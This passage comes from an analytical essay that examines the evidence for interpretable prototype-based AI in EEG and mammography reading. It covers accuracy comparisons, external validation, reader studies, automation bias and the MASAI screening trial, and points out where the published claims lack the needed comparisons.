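| Lateralized rhythmic delta activity | 97.9% | 60.0% |
| Generalized rhythmic delta activity | 100% | 88.1% |
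| Other | 98.9% | 62.4% |
| Weighted average | 100% | 77.0% |

A conventional test would require at least 95%. When the analysis draws patients, only lateralized periodic discharges reach that level, and the overall figure is 77%. The figure for seizures is only 80.6% even when the analysis draws segments. The precision-recall results are somewhat stronger, at 93.6% overall when the analysis draws patients, but still below 95%.

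The 77% may be unreliable. A fair comparison scores both models on the same draw of patients, since a draw with many hard cases lowers both scores. The intervals in the preprint suggest that its comparison did not do this. Drawing patients instead of segments widened the 95% interval for ProtoPMed-EEG's overall AUROC from 0.90–0.91 to 0.88–0.93, but SPaRCNet's stayed at 0.89–0.90, which makes sense only if its scores still came from drawing segments. Using the same draws for both models could well favour ProtoPMed-EEG more clearly.

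Even if ProtoPMed-EEG does outperform SPaRCNet, its prototypes may have little to do with it. ProtoPMed-EEG uses 50 seconds of EEG, while SPaRCNet uses 10, and the raters could see the surrounding seconds when they chose their labels. ProtoPMed-EEG also starts from SPaRCNet's trained weights and receives further training. To isolate the effect of the prototypes, one would have to give a black-box model the same 50 seconds and the same extra training.

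The evidence supports equal accuracy but doesn't settle whether the interpretable model is more accurate. Equal accuracy is enough for Rudin's argument, and this result is based on far more patients than IAIA-BL's.

### At a second hospital

Barnett and colleagues also tested the model on 1,500 samples from 327 patients at Brigham and Women's Hospital. Average AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.85, and the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.74 to 0.61. The difference in the mix of patterns between the two hospitals probably does not explain the drop. "Other" made up 60% of the new samples and 22% of the old ones, but the preprint's appendix describes resampling the new data to match the old mix.

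This drop is much smaller than IAIA-BL's on margins at Emory, but the test was also easier. Both hospitals are in Boston, and at least six of the ten experts who labelled the new samples had also helped create the original dataset, so the two sets were probably labelled in similar ways. The paper gives no figures for SPaRCNet on the new samples, so it is unclear whether the interpretable model generalizes any better than the black box.

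### A map of the continuum

The team also used the network to look for evidence of the continuum. An algorithm called PaCMAP converts each recording's numbers into two coordinates, placing recordings with similar numbers close together on a map. The map has an arm for each class, with dense threads of points between the arms. Barnett and colleagues argue that if the classes were separate, they would form disconnected islands. The team also made videos that step through real recordings along the path from one pattern to another.

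The map is weaker evidence than it looks, because the distances on it come from the model's class scores. A recording whose scores are split between two classes lands between their arms, whatever the reason for the split. A network that had to tell apples from tomatoes in blurry photographs would give many of them scores close to 50–50. A map of those scores would show a smooth path from apples to tomatoes, even though no fruit is part apple and part tomato.

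Dual-class prototypes add to the difficulty, since the designers added them to fill the space between classes. They cannot be the only cause of the starfish shape, however, because Jing and colleagues got a similar one from the output probabilities of SPaRCNet, which has no prototypes. The network's uncertainty was greatest near the centre, and Jing and colleagues also interpreted the shape as support for a continuum. Degano and colleagues, who trained a different network on a public version of the data, interpreted the overlapping areas on their own map as places where the network's classification is uncertain.

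The software can also draw the map from the 1,275 latent features. That version does not depend on the class scores, but no flat map can preserve all the distances between points in so many dimensions. Two recordings that are next to each other on the map may be far apart in the latent space, and the algorithm may have created a bridge or a gap. The team found the same shape when it trained models from different random starting points, which rules out an accident of one training run but not the other explanations.

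The experts' votes provide better evidence. On recordings that the model placed between classes, its probabilities closely matched how the votes split. According to the preprint, accuracy also got much worse when the team added a penalty that pushes classes apart in latent space, perhaps because it penalized the network for correctly placing ambiguous recordings between classes. Together with the videos, these results make a good case that many recordings fall between the named patterns. They don't establish that the patterns are stages of one underlying process in the brain. Testing that would require data beyond labels, such as measurements of how individual patients' EEGs change from hour to hour.

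### The part that stays opaque

Barnett and colleagues say the explanations have "perfect fidelity" to the model's calculation. But as with ProtoPNet, only the final steps are interpretable, and the team acknowledges that a clinician must guess how much of a match is due to the height of the waves or the time between peaks. Every comparison also depends on features from SPaRCNet, the black box that the lab set out to replace.

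One indirect check is whether recordings that are close in latent space share a label. The team found the ten nearest neighbours of each test segment. On average, 71% of them had the same label as the segment, compared with 65% for SPaRCNet. For seizures, the figures were 31% and 23%. So the latent space is better organised than SPaRCNet's, but most of a seizure's nearest neighbours are not seizures according to the panel. Some of the matches may also be near-copies from the same stretch of the same patient's recording, which would raise both models' scores.

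The lab has since extended the approach to interictal epileptiform discharges, the brief spikes that help doctors diagnose epilepsy. *ProtoEEGNet* (Tang, Willard and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype network built to detect them. This network was the forerunner of the one in *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs*.

### Automated reading in 2025 and 2026

Hospitals already commonly use software that detects spikes and seizures, according to *Seminar in Epileptology* (2025), but a specialist still has to check its output, interpret the recording and write the report. *Rewiring the brain* (2026) reviews uses of AI in epilepsy and finds that EEG reading has the strongest case for near-term clinical use, as supervised decision support. Its best evidence comes from SCORE-AI, a network trained on 30,493 routine EEGs. In a test on recordings from several centres, SCORE-AI correctly identified 90%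 of the normal recordings and 87% of the abnormal ones, compared with 73% and 93% for the consensus of three experts.

Routine EEGs are easier to classify than those recorded in intensive care. *The present and future of seizure detection, prediction, and forecasting* notes that SCORE-AI's training data contained very few seizures. The review calls SPaRCNet the current standard for critical-care EEG but describes seizure detection as an unsolved problem.

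Black-box models, meanwhile, now need little computing power. Degano and colleagues' network is small enough for a low-powered hospital laptop, and its AUROCs on 918 samples from the public data ranged from 0.87 to 0.94. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.84 for seizures but only 0.29 for lateralized rhythmic delta activity. The seizure figure isn't comparable with ProtoPMed-EEG's 0.25, because seizures made up 19% of Degano's samples. The network did less well on continuous recordings of 135 seizures in 14 patients at Geneva University Hospital. It detected 76% of the seizures 20 seconds after they began and 89% after 50 seconds, but it also reported a seizure about a fifth of the time when none had started yet.

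## Whether clinicians read better and catch the model's errors

Rudin's lab claims that clinicians who use its models will trust them, read more accurately with them, and notice the models' errors. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a radiologist who trusts a model more may accept more of its mistakes, and readers can improve on average just by copying a model that is usually right.

The boldest claim is that clinicians can catch the model's errors. In the IAIA-BL paper, Barnett and colleagues write that the display lets radiologists check whether the output is plausible and overrule it, and that it can alert them to faulty reasoning before a wrong prediction does harm. The Pratt School of Engineering's announcement goes further and says that people working with the model will be able to recognise when it is wrong and why.

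### A spiculated mass called circumscribed

In one such error shown in the paper, the network classified a spiculated mass as circumscribed. The display highlights only the smooth edge at the top of the mass, not the spicules at the bottom. A radiologist can work out from this that the network matched the smooth part to its circumscribed prototypes and missed the rest. This kind of error is dangerous because a higher circumscribed score lowers the estimated chance of cancer and could count against a biopsy.

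In this example, a radiologist who sees the spicules will reject "circumscribed" whatever the display highlights, but one who overlooks them gets little warning. Partial highlighting is also normal when the network is right, as in the indistinct mass whose sharp left side matched circumscribed prototypes. So the display explains this error well to someone who already suspects it. Testing whether it helps anyone find such errors would require a study of readers who don't know the answer.

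Barnett and colleagues left reader studies and measures of trust to future work. The only reader study published since seems to be a 2023 pilot, which Ou, Barnett and colleagues describe in *A User Interface to Communicate Interpretable AI Decisions to Radiologists*. Three readers judged masses from 75 patients with and without the model's help. The interface showed the predicted margin and the model's confidence, and readers could open panels with the two best-matching prototypes.

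The three readers, all co-authors, were a radiologist, a professor of medical physics and Barnett, a graduate student who had helped to build the model. When the AI was right, all three became more confident. When it was wrong, the physicist's estimates of malignancy got worse, Barnett's still improved and the radiologist's hardly changed. Ou and colleagues rightly draw no general conclusions from three people, but the physicist's result is at least a counterexample to the claim that users will recognise the model's errors.

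The readers also found some explanations confusing. The network sometimes gave low similarity scores to cases that looked very alike, and it sometimes highlighted a whole circumscribed mass instead of its edge. In several cases, the two best matches came from the same image or patient. Ou and colleagues count this feedback as a benefit of interpretability, since users of a black box could not have given it. The feedback can help developers debug the model, but it doesn't help a radiologist decide about the patient they are assessing.

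In a 2023 poster on the project, Mitra, Barnett and Rudin report handling repeated matches by displaying a neighbouring prototype instead. This gives the radiologist a second case, though perhaps not the one that contributed second most to the score. They also planned a larger study with more radiologists and trainees. No results from such a study seem to have appeared by December 2026.

### Eight readers and 100 EEGs

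The evidence for ProtoPMed-EEG is better. Barnett and colleagues invited 13 people to a reader study, and eight finished it. They included a nurse, an EEG technician, and doctors from fields such as neurology, stroke and dermatology. None was an EEG expert, which suits a tool meant partly for wards without one.

After some basic training, each reader classified the same 100 samples twice, two weeks apart, once with AI and once without. The team randomly chose which readers would use the AI first. For the test, the team picked samples on which the expert raters had largely agreed, with equal numbers from each of the six classes. Readers could also answer "no idea".

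Average accuracy rose from 47% to 71%. The individual results come from the appendix to the study's preprint, *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*.

| Reader | Round with AI | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Second | 41% | 80% | 39 |
| 2 | Second | 40% | 64% | 24 |
| 3 | Second | 47% | 65% | 18 |
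| 5 | Second | 48% | 75% | 27 |
| 8 | Second | 52% | 79% | 27 |
| 4 | First | 48% | 82% | 34 |
| 6 | First | 44% | 59% | 15 |
| 7 | First | 56% | 67% | 11 |

Every reader improved with the AI, and the lowest score with it (59%) was higher than the best score without it (56%). Practice probably explains little of the improvement. Readers who had the AI in the second round scored an average of 27 points higher with it than without it, and those who had it in the first round scored 20 points higher. If practice raised everyone's second-round score by the same amount, it added about 3.5 points and the AI added about 23.5.

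With AI, readers also agreed with each other more often (62%, up from 47%), and kappa rose from 0.35 to 0.54. They correctly identified 65% of the seizures with AI's help and 45% without it. They took about 32 seconds per sample with AI and 25 without, but the slowdown is uncertain because the preprint and the journal version report different spreads for these times.

Seven readers answered a survey afterwards. All seven felt they had become better at identifying the patterns after the round with AI, compared with three after the round without it. All would recommend the system to professionals learning to read these patterns. The published survey results don't include a measure of trust.

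Good evidence supports the claim that clinicians read more accurately with the model, at least for non-experts and clear-cut samples. The study provides less evidence about borderline recordings, which are common in intensive care and which the dual-class prototypes were meant to handle.

### The comparison that is missing

It is much less clear that the explanations caused the improvement. In the round with AI, readers saw a bar chart of the model's predictions with one matched case, and no group saw the predictions alone. A reader could ignore the matched case, choose the answer with the tallest bar and still do much better than before.

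Suppose, for example, that the model was right on 85 of the 100 samples. A reader who is right 47% of the time alone, and who copies the model on 63% of the samples without looking at any matched cases, would score 0.63 × 85% + 0.37 × 47% ≈ 71%, which is the average the study found.

The 85% is invented because neither the journal article nor the preprint's appendix gives the model's accuracy on these 100 samples. Neither gives the readers' accuracy when the model was wrong, which would test the claim about catching errors. The team must have had the data to calculate both. If the model alone scored above 82%, every reader would have done better by always copying it.

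The predictions may have mattered more than the matching EEGs, judging by the readers' comments. One reader wrote that the probabilities were useful. Another complained that the AI "seemed to struggle the most with coming up with comparable eeg."

Duke's press article, *AI Helps Medical Professionals Read Confusing EEGs to Save Lives* (Kingery, 2024), claims that the readers did better than those who had used a similar black box in "a previous study". The article doesn't name that study, and neither version of the paper reports such a comparison. Even if the study exists, different readers and samples could easily explain the difference. The subheading's claim that the model almost doubled accuracy is true only for reader 1.

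Another group, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, ran the missing comparison on a different task in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025). They asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. Their model belongs to the same family as ProtoPNet and explains its estimates with prototypes. The participants judged 65 images at each of three stages.

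| Stage | Average error |
|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 23.5 days |
| With the model's prediction | 15.7 days |
| With the prediction and prototype explanation | 14.3 days |

The prediction accounted for 7.8 of the 9.2 days of improvement. The remaining 1.4 days, gained when clinicians also saw the explanations, were not statistically significant, and practice may have contributed because the explanations always came last. Some clinicians got worse when they saw the explanations. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Ten participants are too few to rule out a modest benefit from the explanations. The clinicians also don't normally judge fetal age by eye, so they had good reason to defer to a model whose average error was 9.4 days. But if the EEG readers responded in the same way, most of their 24-point gain came from the bar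 chart.

### Whether the matches look alike to specialists

A reader can use a matched case to check the model only if they can see the resemblance. The lab tested this with ProtoEEG-kNN, the spike-detecting network in *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs*. Each sample is one second of EEG from 37 channels. Eight specialists voted on whether it contained a spike, and they disagreed on 81% of the samples, so the network learns to predict the share of votes for a spike.

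ProtoEEG-kNN does away with a small set of prototypes and compares each new sample with all 12,411 training samples:

1. It turns each channel into its own list of numbers.
2. It compares each channel with the same channel of the stored case in four ways: by the angle between the two lists in latent space, and by the range, variance and frequencies of the signal.
3. It adds up the channels' similarities, giving more weight to those in which SpikeNet, an earlier black-box spike detector, finds stronger signs of a spike.
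4. It takes the ten most similar training samples and averages their vote shares.

If all eight specialists had seen a spike in six of the ten samples and none had in the other four, the prediction would be 60%. A screen could show all ten samples, so the clinician would see everything that entered the final sum. But nobody can vet 12,411 samples in advance, the way a radiologist can vet IAIA-BL's eleven prototypes.

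ProtoEEG-kNN classified 81% of 1,937 test samples correctly, with an AUROC of 0.88. SpikeNet scored 77% and 0.84, and a standard prototype network that the team trained for comparison scored 80% and 0.87. The team has not yet tested ProtoEEG-kNN on other patient populations.

The team then showed 100 clear spikes to four neurologists and one EEG fellow, who ranked four possible matches for each spike by similarity without knowing where the matches came from. Three were different networks' top matches, and the fourth was a random sample with the same label.

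| Source of the match | How often specialists ranked it best |
|---|---|
| ProtoEEG-kNN | 47% |
| Deep kNN | 37% |
| Random sample with the same label | 10% |
| Standard prototype network | 5% |

The standard prototype network was nearly as accurate as ProtoEEG-kNN, and its explanation was equally part of its calculation. Yet specialists preferred a random spike to the one the network selected as its best match. So a model can be accurate, and its explanation can correctly identify the case it used, while that case does little to help check the answer. Here again, the network's measure of similarity differs from what people see as similar, this time with specialists judging medical images.

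Much of ProtoEEG-kNN's advantage probably comes from searching so many cases. Deep kNN also searches the training samples but lacks the added clinical features, and it still did far better than the standard network. When the team removed those features and the channel weights from ProtoEEG-kNN, its AUROC rose slightly, to 0.885. The paper shows examples of the full version finding closer matches, but the specialists did not rank the reduced versions.

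These results don't directly apply to ProtoPMed-EEG, although it also has a small set of prototypes. Spikes vary widely in shape, so a few stored examples may represent them poorly, whereas ProtoPMed-EEG mostly classifies repeating patterns. The preprint shows cases where its nearest neighbours resemble the prototype in the height and timing of the waves. A blind ranking like the one for spikes would show whether the results hold for ProtoPMed-EEG, but the lab has not published one.

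### When the advice is wrong

Clinicians often follow wrong advice from a computer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed new AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

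Errors of omission may be especially hard to catch. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports on a study of 60 mammograms, including 14 in which the AI had missed something. In that study, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median reader's sensitivity dropped from 71% to 39% when the AI missed a cancer. Readers also looked at those cancers less often and more briefly. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI but looked at less of the breast (9.5% of its area, down from 11.1%).

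In the mass that IAIA-BL misread, the spicules that showed the error were at the bottom edge, which the display did not highlight. If highlights draw attention, the display could make a radiologist less likely to notice those spicules. No one has tested this with IAIA-BL.

The best recent evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance comes from post hoc heat maps, not from the kind of interpretable model Rudin's lab builds. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI advice, and then with advice and heat maps. They secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one BI-RADS category. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, when radiologists saw the altered advice before making their own decision, they followed it in 36% of cases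 without heat maps and 18% with them. When they saw it after a first reading, the share who wrongly revised their answer fell from 34% without heat maps to 17% with them.

The effect is large, but the setup may exaggerate it. The heat maps came in the last of three rounds with the same mammograms, although the rounds were at least a month apart. The errors were also artificial. If the heat maps still reflected the AI's original output, they may have contradicted the altered advice and exposed the error. With a real error, the heat map would match the wrong advice, as the smooth top edge matched IAIA-BL's wrong answer.

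Nicolson and colleagues used a model's real errors and found a smaller effect. They counted reliance as appropriate when a clinician relied on a model estimate that was better than their own, or did not rely on one that was worse. Reliance was appropriate in 66% of cases with predictions alone and 69% with prototype explanations, but the difference was not significant. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which kind of explanation works better. Testing the lab's claim would require comparing three groups of readers, who see a prediction alone, a prediction with a heat map, or a prediction with prototypes. The study would also need to score readers separately on the cases the model gets wrong.

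### Trust and adoption

Studies of whether explanations increase trust have had mixed results. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, a 2024 review, covers seven studies of medical imaging. Four found that explanations were associated with greater trust, two found little or no effect, and one was inconclusive. In Nicolson and colleagues' experiment, average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" went from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5 after participants saw the explanations, not a significant change. Participants' confidence in their own estimates rose slightly, although some found the explanations very confusing.

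Barnett and colleagues also argue that an AI tool must show its reasoning to gain clinical acceptance. The Swedish MASAI trial of AI in breast screening is hard to reconcile with this claim. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists, and Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both groups had a specificity of 98.5%. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, adds that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but not significantly so.

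The trial used Transpara, a commercial deep neural network. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that it sent examinations with low or intermediate risk to one radiologist and those with high risk to two, and also gave the radiologists decision support. According to *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, which tested an earlier version, Transpara marks suspicious regions, scores each from 1 to 100 and gives the whole examination a risk score from 1 to 10. These outputs include no past cases and don't show which features made a region suspicious, so Transpara is a black box by Rudin's standard.

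A screening programme can therefore use AI that isn't interpretable in Rudin's sense, and patients can benefit from it. The trial didn't compare Transpara with an interpretable model, so an interpretable one might do better. A radiologist still read every mammogram, and part of the benefit may have come from sending the riskiest ones to two readers, which can be done without an explanation from the model. Explanations may also matter more for the lab's own tasks. A radiologist can examine a marked spot on a mammogram, but a nurse who sees "lateralized periodic discharges, 97%" may have no other way to judge whether the label is right.
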